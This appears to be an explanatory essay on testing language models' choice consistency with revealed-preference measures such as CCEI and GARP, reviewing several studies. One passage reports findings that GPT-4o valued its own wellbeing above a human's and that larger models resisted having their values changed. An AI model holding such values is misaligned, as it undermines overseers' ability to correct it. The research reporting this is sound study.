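A CCEI of 1 shows that some utility function fits the choices in the run, provided there are no exact ties, which are very unlikely with random prices. Rawat advises against concluding from this that the model has coherent goals it would also pursue in other conversations. Results on these tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices, so he treats them as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function.

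### Simple rules that score 1

A one-line program can get a perfect score. Suppose it spends a fixed share $s$ of its budget on the first good and the rest on the second, whatever the prices. With income $m$ it buys

$$a^* = \frac{s\,m}{p_1}, \qquad b^* = \frac{(1-s)\,m}{p_2}.$$

These are also the choices of someone who maximises $U(a,b) = a^s\,b^{1-s}$, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas utility function. To prove it, take any other bundle $(a,b)$ that costs no more than $m$. Then

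$$s\,\frac{a}{a^*} + (1-s)\,\frac{b}{b^*} = \frac{p_1 a + p_2 b}{m} \leq 1.$$

The left side is a weighted average of $a/a^*$ and $b/b^*$. The geometric version of that average, with the same weights, is never larger, so

$$\left(\frac{a}{a^*}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{b}{b^*}\right)^{1-s} \leq 1,$$

which means that $U(a,b) \leq U(a^*,b^*)$. The program's bundle is therefore the best affordable one in every round. It passes GARP at any prices and over any number of rounds, so a more powerful test would not catch it.

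Other simple rules pass for the same reason. The last column of this table gives the motive an observer might infer if the two goods were money for the chooser and money for a stranger.

| Rule | Utility function it maximises | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|
| Spend a fixed share on each good | $a^s b^{1-s}$ | Balance, with weight $s$ on oneself |
| Buy equal quantities | $\min\{a, b\}$ | Strict equality |
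| Buy only the cheaper good | $a + b$ | The largest total, whoever gets it |
| Divide points in proportion to the exchange rates | $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ | A compromise between total and equality |
| Buy only the first good | $a$ | Selfishness |

GPT-3.5 divided points roughly in proportion to the exchange rates. It did much the same when dividing them between meat and tomatoes as when dividing them between itself and a stranger, so it would be rash to conclude that it has a view about fairness.

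People who ask about a model's goals usually want to know what it will do when circumstances change, and a researcher can test that directly. If asset A becomes much more likely to pay out than asset B, someone who cares about the money will buy more of A, while a program that always splits its points evenly will keep doing so. An economist could argue that anything that chooses as if it maximised $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$ has those preferences in the only sense that matters, because the theory never claimed to describe what happens inside the chooser. That position is consistent, but it implies that a spreadsheet that chooses this way also has preferences.

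### Different goals behind the same choices

Even if a model maximises something, a perfect score doesn't show what it maximises. Andrews notes that many utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices, and some of them represent quite different goals.

Suppose assets A and B pay 1 and 0.1 dollars per point in one round and 0.1 and 1 in another, and the model puts all 100 points on the better-paying asset both times. If $a$ and $b$ are the dollars earned from A and B, these choices maximise $a + b$, so the model's goal may be only to maximise the total. But the same choices also maximise $(a+50)(b+50)$, which favours an even split of any given total, though not enough to outweigh a tenfold difference in rates. At rates of 0.8 and 1, maximising the first function would mean putting all the points on B, while maximising the second would mean putting about 44 on A.

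Rounds with closer rates would separate these two functions but leave other candidates, so it helps to estimate a specific function and check its predictions on new choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues take this approach to decisions under uncertainty in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then estimate how bad each kind of outcome must be by the model's standards for its decisions to make sense. The method works only if the model acts on the probabilities it states. In related work that Andrews cites, Yamin and colleagues found that stated probabilities did not fully explain models' choices.

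### Consistent in each frame, inconsistent across them

A score also covers only the frame in which the model made its choices. Suppose a model has an income of 1 and sees the same two goods in two different frames:

| | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of the other frame's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame A | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Frame B | (1, 2) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Each frame alone has a CCEI of 1. The CCEI would stay at 1 in each frame after 25 rounds if the model bought only the first good in frame A and only the second in frame B, because the functions $a$ and $b$ would fit those choices. But when we pool the two choices in the table, each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other. Both cost ratios are 0.5, so the pooled CCEI is 0.5. The money pump index is also 0.5, and the Houtman–Maks index is 1/2.

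Averaging the two separate scores would give 1 and hide the problem. Chen and colleagues scored each wording of their task separately, so even if GPT-3.5 had scored 1 on every wording, we wouldn't know whether one utility function fitted its choices across all of them.

In a pooled test, the budgets in one frame have to cross those in the other, or choices from different frames can't contradict each other. Pooling also makes the run longer, and longer runs tend to score lower. A fair comparison would compare a pooled run of 25 rounds from each frame with 50 rounds from a single frame.

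Echenique describes a consumer whose purchases alternate between two selves, Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde. Each self spends fixed shares of the budget and would score 1 if tested alone, but their combined purchases violate GARP. He regards unstable preferences as the general model of irrational choice, because any choices can be explained by preferences that change often enough. The same reasoning supports pooling a model's choices across frames, because if every prompt could have its own preferences, no set of choices could fail the test.

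#### Should different contexts have the same preferences?

One can reasonably object to pooling all of a model's choices, because a model should invest differently for a retired couple than for a hedge fund, and that difference is not a contradiction. Andrews's advice to keep one role throughout each set of questions allows for this. But he does count contradictions between paraphrases, and he suggests including several descriptions of the same problem in one set.

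These positions are compatible if we ask whether a change of frame gives the model a reason to choose differently. A new client does, but rewriting "0.8 dollars per point" as "1.25 points per dollar" doesn't. Some cases are harder to judge, such as a formal prompt that might suggest that the client is cautious. Researchers should decide which differences count as reasons before they score the choices, because afterwards they could excuse almost any contradiction as a change of context.

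Fixing the role also limits what a high score can show. A model that is consistently cautious as an adviser and consistently bold as a trader can evidently keep to a role, but its high scores don't show whether it has preferences of its own that persist across roles.

### Choices that satisfy GARP and still look like mistakes

GARP does not depend on what the goods are. When the goods are assets that pay out with known probabilities, choices can satisfy GARP and still be hard to defend.

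Suppose assets A and B are equally likely to pay out and the model always puts all 100 points on A. Its CCEI is 1, but when A pays 0.5 dollars per point and B pays 1, it chooses an even chance of 50 dollars over an even chance of 100. This violates *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one should never choose a gamble when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some.

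*Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023) adapts the CCEI to catch such choices. Since the two assets are equally likely to pay, a bundle $(a,b)$ and its mirror image $(b,a)$ are equally good. The adapted test compares the chosen bundle with its own mirror image and with those of the other bundles. The mirror image of (50, 0) is (0, 50), which would have cost only 50 of the 100 points, so this choice alone lowers the adapted score to 0.5.

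#### Nested efficiency scores

Polisson, Quah and Renou published a more general method in 2020, and *Ever since Ellsberg* extends it to unknown probabilities. The method shrinks the budgets, as the CCEI does, until a utility function of a particular kind fits the choices, and it gives a separate score for each kind. The first score allows any continuous and increasing function, the next allows only those that respect stochastic dominance, and the last allows only expected utility.

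Here is how the expected utility score works in a small case, again with equally likely assets:

| | Dollars per point | Points on A and B | Bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | A 1, B 0.5 | 40 and 60 | (40, 30) |
| Round 2 | A 1, B 0.8 | 75 and 25 | (75, 20) |

The second bundle would have cost 115 points in round 1, so the choices satisfy GARP. In each round, the model gets more dollars from the asset with the better rate, and its choices also respect stochastic dominance. The first two scores are both 1.

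For expected utility, we need to give each amount of money a value so that the chosen bundle has the highest total value in its budget. The method considers only 0 and the amounts that appear in the choices, here 20, 30, 40 and 75. The values 10, 13, 14 and 20 work for these amounts, with 0 for nothing. The chosen bundle scores 14 + 13 = 27 in round 1, against 26 for the next best combination, and 20 + 10 = 30 in round 2, against 28. We don't need to check the amounts in between, because rounding them down to the nearest listed amount never makes a bundle unaffordable. The expected utility score is therefore also 1. If no values had worked, the method would have shrunk the budgets until some did.

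#### The Echenique–Saito test

In this example, a dollar adds more utility between 40 and 75 than between 30 and 40, so the chooser likes risk over part of the range. Echenique and Saito's test rules that out because it requires a concave utility function for money.

The two choices fail their test. In round 2 the model has more of A and less of B than in round 1. With a concave function, an extra dollar from A is then worth no more to it than before, and an extra dollar from B is worth at least as much. The model should therefore have needed a lower relative price to buy so much of A, but A's price relative to B rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The product of price ratios in their condition is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which is above the limit of 1. Different beliefs about the odds wouldn't change this result, because the same beliefs apply in both rounds and cancel out.

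Andrews turns this test into a score, $E$. The failure requires both of two payoff comparisons, 75 against 40 for asset A and 30 against 20 for asset B. At level $e$, a comparison counts only if the smaller payoff is less than $e$ times the larger. The ratios are 0.53 and 0.67, so the comparison for asset B drops out when $e$ falls to 2/3, which removes the failure and makes $E$ 2/3. Andrews proves that $E$ equals 1 exactly when the choices pass, so it has no equivalent of the CCEI's cost-efficient violations. At fixed prices, $E$ also changes continuously with the choices if all payoffs are positive. Because $E$ compares payoffs and the CCEI compares costs, an $E$ of 0.67 doesn't mean the same as a CCEI of 0.67.

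*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) measures the distance differently, by how much one would have to adjust beliefs, prices or utilities between rounds for expected utility to fit. Andrews finds this less suitable for training a model because the measure depends on the choices only through the order of the payoffs, so most small improvements leave it unchanged.

#### How strict should the standard be?

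People do badly on the stricter tests. Of the 20 people in *Ever since Ellsberg* who satisfied GARP perfectly, only one also satisfied the most lenient form of stochastic dominance, and nobody's choices fitted expected utility with equal odds. About 68% of all 154 people scored above 0.9 on the lenient dominance test, compared with 29% on expected utility. Andrews found no study that had run such a test on a language model.

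A failure isn't always a mistake, though. In that experiment each asset paid out in one of three states, and people knew only that the second state had a probability of a third. Suppose someone buys (2, 3, 1) at prices (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) at prices (3, 2, 1). Both bundles cost 11 and each would have cost 13 in the other round, so GARP holds. In the first round the person buys more of the second asset than of the first, even though the first is cheaper. With fixed beliefs, that makes sense only if the first state has a probability below a third. By the same reasoning, the second round makes sense only if the third state has a probability below a third. These two probabilities add up to two-thirds, so they can't both be below a third.

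The person may dislike unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. A stricter standard can penalise this caution, which Andrews points out some people would want in an AI system that faces real uncertainty.

Stricter tests also miss some simple rules. Buying only the first asset fails the stochastic dominance test, but splitting points evenly, or in proportion to the exchange rates, is consistent with maximizing expected utility with a concave utility function and equally likely outcomes. Either splitting rule would get a perfect score on every test in this section so far.

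### Training a model to be consistent

Andrews proposes using these scores to train models as well as to test them. A program would generate budget problems and collect the model's answers, and training would penalise the model by 1 − CCEI. Training would also penalise it by 1 − $E$ for risky choices, and for giving probabilities that would let someone construct a set of bets it is certain to lose. None of this needs human ratings or correct answers. A second model could search for problems on which the first is likely to contradict itself.

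If the penalty reaches zero and the problems rule out ties, some utility function fits all the answers collected. The developer doesn't have to specify that function. But the model's choice from the next budget could still be inconsistent with those answers.

A model could also reach zero by learning to put half its points on each good. This would work at any prices and in any wording, because a model that ignores prices can't be confused by how a question states them. Adding paraphrases to the training set would expose many other inconsistencies but wouldn't change this rule. The model would be perfectly consistent but useless for shopping. Andrews says that a model could satisfy every axiom with an arbitrary utility function, and that developers would need other signals besides the penalty to make its choices good.

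A training penalty based on the CCEI would also have a practical problem, because the CCEI is always a single ratio from the table of costs. Small changes to most of the model's choices would not change the penalty, so each training step would tend to correct one contradiction and leave the rest uncorrected.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, also worry that the penalty might disturb training in unexpected ways, and they point out that someone has to choose its weight and that other research has found the CCEI sensitive to the design of the experiment. They put consistency into the training data instead. They generated 50,000 imaginary consumers by drawing random bundles and rejecting any that would have violated GARP. They then fine-tuned Chronos-2, Amazon's forecasting model, on these histories and had it predict the choices of the 154 people from *Ever since Ellsberg*.

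Chronos-2 received each person's first 35 choices and predicted up to 15 more. Fine-tuning reduced its error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% for predictions further ahead, even though 134 of the 154 people violated GARP. This is good evidence that consistent examples can teach a model how purchases respond to prices, but Chronos-2 only predicts what other people will choose, so the result isn't evidence about its own goals.

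### Do larger models develop coherent values?

The strongest claim that language models have coherent goals comes from a different kind of experiment. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. Mazeika and colleagues presented the pairs in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome. Their method gives outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and predicts that the model will choose $x$ over $y$ with probability

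$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts the standardised gap into a probability using the normal distribution.

The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This open-ended test goes further than a GARP score because it checks whether the utilities predict a different kind of answer.

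Mazeika and colleagues found some alarming values. They fitted curves to how each model's utility grew with the number of lives saved in different countries, and used them to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's. Larger models' choices showed more resistance to having their values changed, although they also tended to show more opposition to gaining power by force. If these findings are right, making a model more coherent could make it pursue bad goals more reliably.

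#### The challenge from graded outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that the values are as coherent as this suggests. They borrow a philosopher's point that one can fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices without learning how the chooser would treat new cases. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

For each statement taken from Mazeika and colleagues' list, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse variations and three better ones. The original and its variations formed a seven-step ladder, and 100 ladders remained after human reviewers and GPT-5.5 checked them. Each model then compared every step with the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A ladder passes against a given statement if the model chooses each step over that statement at least as often as it chooses any worse step.

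On average, 59.5% of these comparisons passed. The table shows the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning:

| Share of comparisons that passed | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

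Reasoning helped every model tested except GLM-4.5. Size mattered less than one would expect from the earlier study, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both settings. When the models directly compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce regularities from their training data and do not yet have coherent values.

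#### How far apart are the two studies?

The results conflict less than they appear to. A ladder has six upward steps, and a small dip at any one of them makes the whole comparison fail. If dips occurred independently, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a dip at about one step in twelve. Seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 times. The steps also helped to predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held back. So the models do have preferences that mostly follow the ladder's order, with frequent local errors. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some of those errors may occur because neighbouring steps are too similar to tell apart.

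The ladder test can also be too lenient. A model that always rejects the ladder statement, however good it becomes, passes with a win rate that stays at zero, much as simple rules can pass GARP. This leniency may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate. Its average win rates barely rose along the ladders, and it showed a statistically clear upward trend in only 58% of comparisons with reasoning on, the lowest share of any model.

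The new evidence on scale is thinner. Only the GPT-5.4 family appears in three sizes, and developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. These results show that a larger model isn't always more coherent, but they don't disprove a trend across 23 models of very different abilities. Andrews describes the claim that coherence emerges with scale as contested. Running both tests on the same models and recording the size of each dip as well as whether one occurred would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

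## What does a low score show?

A low CCEI shows that no utility function comes close to fitting the choices at the prices the researcher recorded, but it doesn't show the cause. The model may have misread the task or made arithmetic mistakes. Its answers may vary because they are sampled at random, or because the model is nearly indifferent between the options. Its preferences may have changed during the run, or they may differ between contexts. The model lacks a single stable goal only in these last two cases.

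### One goal, read backwards

A model can score low even if its goal never changes. Suppose its goal is to get as many units as possible, of either good, with an income of 1. It should spend everything on the cheaper good, but it mixes up the two prices. At prices (2, 1) it spends everything on good 1 and gets (0.5, 0). At prices (1, 2) it spends everything on good 2 and gets (0, 0.5). In each round the other bundle would have cost 0.5, so the CCEI is 0.5, the money pump index is 0.5 and the Houtman–Maks index is 1/2.

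The model in the previous section that valued only good 1 in frame A and only good 2 in frame B made the same choices as the model that misread prices, so any score calculated from prices and choices alone must be the same for both. Recalculating the scores at the misread prices wouldn't distinguish them, because both would then have a CCEI of 1.

To tell them apart, we need new choices, with both sets of prices in both frames:

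| | Reads prices backwards | Has a different goal in each frame |
|---|---|---|
| Frame A, prices (2, 1) | Good 1 | Good 1 |
| Frame A, prices (1, 2) | Good 2 | Good 1 |
| Frame B, prices (2, 1) | Good 1 | Good 2 |
| Frame B, prices (1, 2) | Good 2 | Good 2 |

The model that reads prices backwards now has a CCEI of 0.5 within each frame, while the model with two goals has a CCEI of 1 within each frame and 0.5 only when we pool the frames.

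A model that reads the prices correctly but prefers whichever good costs more would make the same choices as one that misreads them. A researcher could distinguish the two by asking the model which good is cheaper.

### Did GPT-3.5 read the rates backwards?

When Chen and colleagues stated prices in points per dollar, GPT-3.5's price correlation in the sharing task was +0.267, so it tended to buy relatively more of whatever cost more. A backwards reading might explain this. We can check by taking the preferences that they estimated from the standard wording and working out what a model with those preferences would buy if it swapped the prices. The ratio of the two quantities would be

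$$\frac{x_1}{x_2} = g \left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{\frac{2\rho - 1}{1-\rho}},$$

where $g$ is a constant that depends on the weight $\alpha$. If $\rho$ is above one half, the exponent is positive and the model buys relatively more of a good when its relative price rises. If $\rho$ is below one half, the model buys relatively less.

| | Estimated $\rho$ | Exponent if read backwards | Observed price correlation |
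|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.488 | −0.05 | −0.053 |
| Now or in a month | 0.466 | −0.13 | −0.116 |
| Self or stranger | 0.520 | +0.08 | +0.267 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.491 | −0.04 | −0.499 |

The exponent and the rank correlation have the same sign in all four tasks, and both are positive only in the sharing task. Their sizes cannot be compared because they measure different things. The exponents are so close to zero that rounding could easily hide the pattern. In the sharing task, a tenfold rise in the relative price would raise the relative quantity by only 21%.

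Even if GPT-3.5 did read the rates backwards, it must have made other errors too, because its average CCEI of 0.698 is too low for that mistake alone to explain. With the estimated preferences for sharing, a model that always made this mistake would buy between 0.91 and 1.34 dollars for itself per dollar for the stranger, at any rates in the experiment. Choices with such similar proportions can violate GARP only mildly, so the model's CCEI could not fall below about 0.84.

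The model's explanations on the practice questions aren't evidence of a consistent misreading either. In the new wording, it correctly described 1.25 points per kilo of meat as more favourable than 5 points per kilo of tomatoes. In the standard wording, where its choices were almost perfectly consistent, it justified spending more on meat by calling it "more expensive", although meat was again the cheaper good.

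Chen and colleagues could use their existing data to test further whether the model misread the rates. They could recalculate every run's score, treating "1.25 points per dollar" as 1.25 dollars per point. A large rise in the scores would suggest that the model often misread the rates. Some rise could happen by chance, so they would need to compare it with the rise that the same recalculation produces for random choices.

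### What each cause does to the scores

| Cause | CCEI | Houtman–Maks index | Money pump index | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same misreading in every round | Anywhere from very low to 1 | Anywhere from about half to 1 for simple rules | Zero or high, depending on the goal | Ask which good is cheaper, in the format of the task |
| Occasional arithmetic errors | Low if one error is serious | High | Positive in cycles through the faulty rounds | Provide a calculator |
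| Random sampling of answers | Lower if answers vary widely | Lower as more rounds are affected | Higher if answers vary widely | Repeat identical budgets and lower the temperature |
| Near-indifference | Close to 1 | Can be low | Usually close to 0 | Pool repeated answers |
| Preferences that change during the run | Lower for larger changes | At least the share of rounds before or after the change, whichever is larger | Higher for larger changes | Compare early and late rounds |
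| Conflicting preferences | Lower for sharper conflicts | At least the share of rounds under the most common preference | Higher for sharper conflicts | Use the same prices in every frame |

Several causes can lead to the same three scores, so the indices can narrow down the explanation but rarely settle it.

#### Arithmetic errors

Suppose a model divides its points in proportion to the exchange rates but makes one slip. At rates of 0.8 and 0.2, it puts 20 points on the first good and 80 on the second, instead of the reverse, and gets (16, 16). In another round the rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and it correctly gets (31.25, 11.25). The second bundle would have cost about 95 points in the first round, and the first would have cost about 85 in the second. This pair has a CCEI of 0.95 and a money pump index of about 0.10. If all the other choices in a run of 25 are correct, the Houtman–Maks index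 is 0.96.

When Wang and colleagues raised the stakes for Qwen2.5-7B, its scores fell on both the risk task and the sharing task, which suggests trouble with numbers. On the sharing task, the score went from 0.994 to 0.991, 0.968 and 0.935 as the rates grew by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000. Repeating the test with a calculator available to the model would show whether it struggled with the arithmetic or reacted to large sums of money in some other way.

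#### Random sampling

Buchanan and Foster show that sampling from a language model is equivalent to adding random noise to a fixed score for each option, with the temperature setting the size of the noise. If one of two options scores 1 point higher, the model still picks the lower-scoring option 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 12% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the higher-scoring option. Random sampling can therefore make a model with stable preferences choose inconsistently.

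Sampling probably explains little of GPT-3.5's poor performance in the new wording, since Chen and colleagues kept the temperature at 0. Wang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found that it had no significant effect on any of their four models. But they tested this only in the format where even the small models scored well, so sampling might matter more in the formats where those models did badly.

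*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 on choice experiments designed for people, and used Bayesian model selection to judge whether their choices violated either of two models of transitive preference. Most versions satisfied both. The only violations were in versions tuned for chat or for following instructions, so such tuning may sometimes make choices less consistent.

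#### Near-indifference

A model that is nearly indifferent can contradict itself often, but each mistake costs it little. For many goals we can prove that the CCEI and the money pump index reflect this. Suppose the model's utility doubles when both quantities double, and every round has the same budget $m$. Suppose also that the model never wastes more than a share $\delta$ of its budget, so reaching the utility $u_t$ that it reached in round $t$ would have cost at least $(1-\delta)m$. Reaching $u_s$ at the same prices would then have cost at least $u_s/u_t$ times as much, so

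$$\frac{p_t \cdot x_s}{m} \geq (1-\delta)\,\frac{u_s}{u_t}.$$

The utility ratios around a cycle multiply to 1, so the geometric mean of the cost ratios is at least $1-\delta$. Their arithmetic mean and their largest value are also at least $1-\delta$. The CCEI is therefore at least $1-\delta$, and the money pump index of every cycle is at most $\delta$.

If the model never wastes more than 2% of its budget, its CCEI is at least 0.98 and its money pump index is at most 0.02, however many mistakes it makes. Its Houtman–Maks index could still be close to one half. The proof covers all the simple rules in the previous section, because we can rescale their utility functions to double in this way.

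#### Changes during the run

None of the three indices depends on the order of the rounds. A model whose preferences change once, halfway through, can get the same scores as one whose preferences switch every round. To find a single change, a researcher can score the first and second halves separately and compare those scores with the scores of random halves of the same run. The comparison uses random halves rather than the full run because shorter runs tend to score higher.

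If the two halves are much more consistent than the random halves, the model's preferences or its interpretation of the task probably changed. Asking each question in a fresh conversation would show whether the earlier rounds caused the change.

### Which controls have researchers used?

The two main teams that gave budget tasks to language models used some of the available controls:

| Control | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
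|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions | Yes, in each price wording | Yes |
| Different temperatures | 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 |
| Share of invalid answers | Only at temperatures of 0.5 and 1 | Yes |
| Calculator | No | No |
| Identical budgets repeated | No | No |
| Repeated answers pooled before scoring | No | No |
| Choices dropped by the Houtman–Maks index | Not identified | Index not reported |

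Chen and colleagues published the Houtman–Maks and money pump indices only for the standard wording, where most runs were perfect. These indices would have been much more informative for the new price wording and the lists of options, where the scores were low.

#### Comprehension questions

GPT-3.5 answered the comprehension questions correctly, but it may still have misread the scored rounds, because it could write out its working only in the comprehension questions. A check that better matched the scored rounds would ask which good is cheaper, allow only a one-word answer, and put 25 such questions in one prompt.

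Wang and colleagues also gave the models a worked example. Removing it made no significant difference in the risk task, but it lowered the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen in the sharing task and slightly raised GPT-4o's. Some models may therefore have needed the example to understand the sharing task.

#### Repeated budgets

If a model is given the same budget several times, the spread of its answers measures its noise directly. Echenique and colleagues designed the money pump index to also serve as a statistical test that allows for errors in the data, and repeated budgets would show how large those errors are. But at a temperature of 0, an exact repeat will nearly always produce the same answer, so the researcher has to move the question to a different place in the series or change a detail that shouldn't matter.

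The next step is to average the answers to each budget and score the averages. If noise caused the contradictions, most of them should disappear. A model that always reads the prices backwards will keep its low score.

But averaging can also make a model that chooses at random look rational. Random splits average about 50–50 on every budget, and a model that always splits its points evenly has a CCEI of 1. The same happens if a model puts all its points on one good half the time and all on the other the rest of the time. Researchers should therefore report the spread of the answers alongside the pooled score. Buchanan and Foster pooled repeated answers in this way for choices between portfolios, and reported position bias separately.

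#### Invalid answers

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as invalid if the model refused, used the wrong format or allocated a total other than 100 points. In the standard version, only Llama gave invalid answers, in one of its runs on risk. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 12 published experiments on language models, and only four of them reported the share of invalid answers.

#### Finding the choices that don't fit

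The Houtman–Maks index can help to identify which choices cause the inconsistency, but there may be several ways to remove it by dropping the same number of choices. One solution is to take each choice in turn and find the largest consistent set that includes it. If that set is smaller than the largest consistent set overall, the choice is missing from every largest consistent set.

In Echenique's example, nine of Alice's ten choices are consistent with one another if we drop period 10, but the largest consistent set that includes period 10 has only five choices, so period 10 is clearly the exception. Bob switches every period, and his largest consistent set has five choices whichever one we keep. The Houtman–Maks index shows that his choices conflict but gives no reason to treat any one of them as the mistake.

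The researcher can then check what the exceptions have in common. If they all have long decimals, the model probably makes arithmetic errors. If they all come late in the run, its preferences may have changed, or it may have stopped following the instructions.

### Could a trader profit from a low score?

Gustafsson (2022) describes the standard money pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They start with A, trade it for C, trade C for B, and then pay a small sum to trade B for A. They end up with A again but have less money. Unlike the money pump index, this argument requires the person to accept a series of trades.

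Kader calls the trader's business an "exploitative upgrade service". A consumer who bought $x_1$ when $x_2$ was cheaper was apparently willing to pay at least the difference to have $x_1$ instead. To earn that difference, a trader would have to know the choices in advance, and the model would have to repeat them and accept the trades.

The model that reads prices backwards has a money pump index of 0.5, but it should still refuse a direct offer to trade at a loss. Suppose it has half a unit of good 2 and a few coins, and a trader offers half a unit of good 1 in exchange for the good 2 and a coin. The model's only goal is to get as many units as possible, and this trade would lose it a coin without adding any units. It should refuse because the offer contains no prices to misread.

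The model with two goals would accept the offer. In frame A its goal is to get only good 1, so it pays the coin. If the trader then switches to frame B, it will pay another coin to get good 2 back. Real offers can therefore distinguish between these two models even though they have the same index.

A model might also avoid exploitation by looking ahead, or by choosing a plan and sticking to it. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the standard money pump, but argues that other versions work against people who look ahead, and that sticking to a plan has its own problems. Language models may be easier to exploit than people if they start each conversation with no memory of the last, because they cannot detect that they have already paid for the same trade. Keeping a record of transactions might let a model detect this.

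Random noise makes the index less useful to a trader, because the model may not repeat its mistakes. But a trader who can make many offers doesn't need to predict them. If refusing a bad trade scores 3 higher than accepting it, a model at a temperature of 1 will accept about 5% of the time. A trader who can make 1,000 such offers at no cost would have about 47 accepted.

*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the theorem deriving expected utility from axioms does not involve exploitation, so anyone who claims that violating an axiom leads to losses needs a separate argument about trades. The same is true of Afriat's theorem.

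Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper reported in 2025 that traders could directly exploit language models' inconsistent probabilities with sets of bets and their cyclic preferences with sequences of trades. Their work did not use choices from budgets, so we can't use it to estimate how much a trader could make from a model with a given money pump index. To find out, researchers could give several models the budget task, then offer each one the trades that its choices suggest it would accept, and compare its losses with its index.
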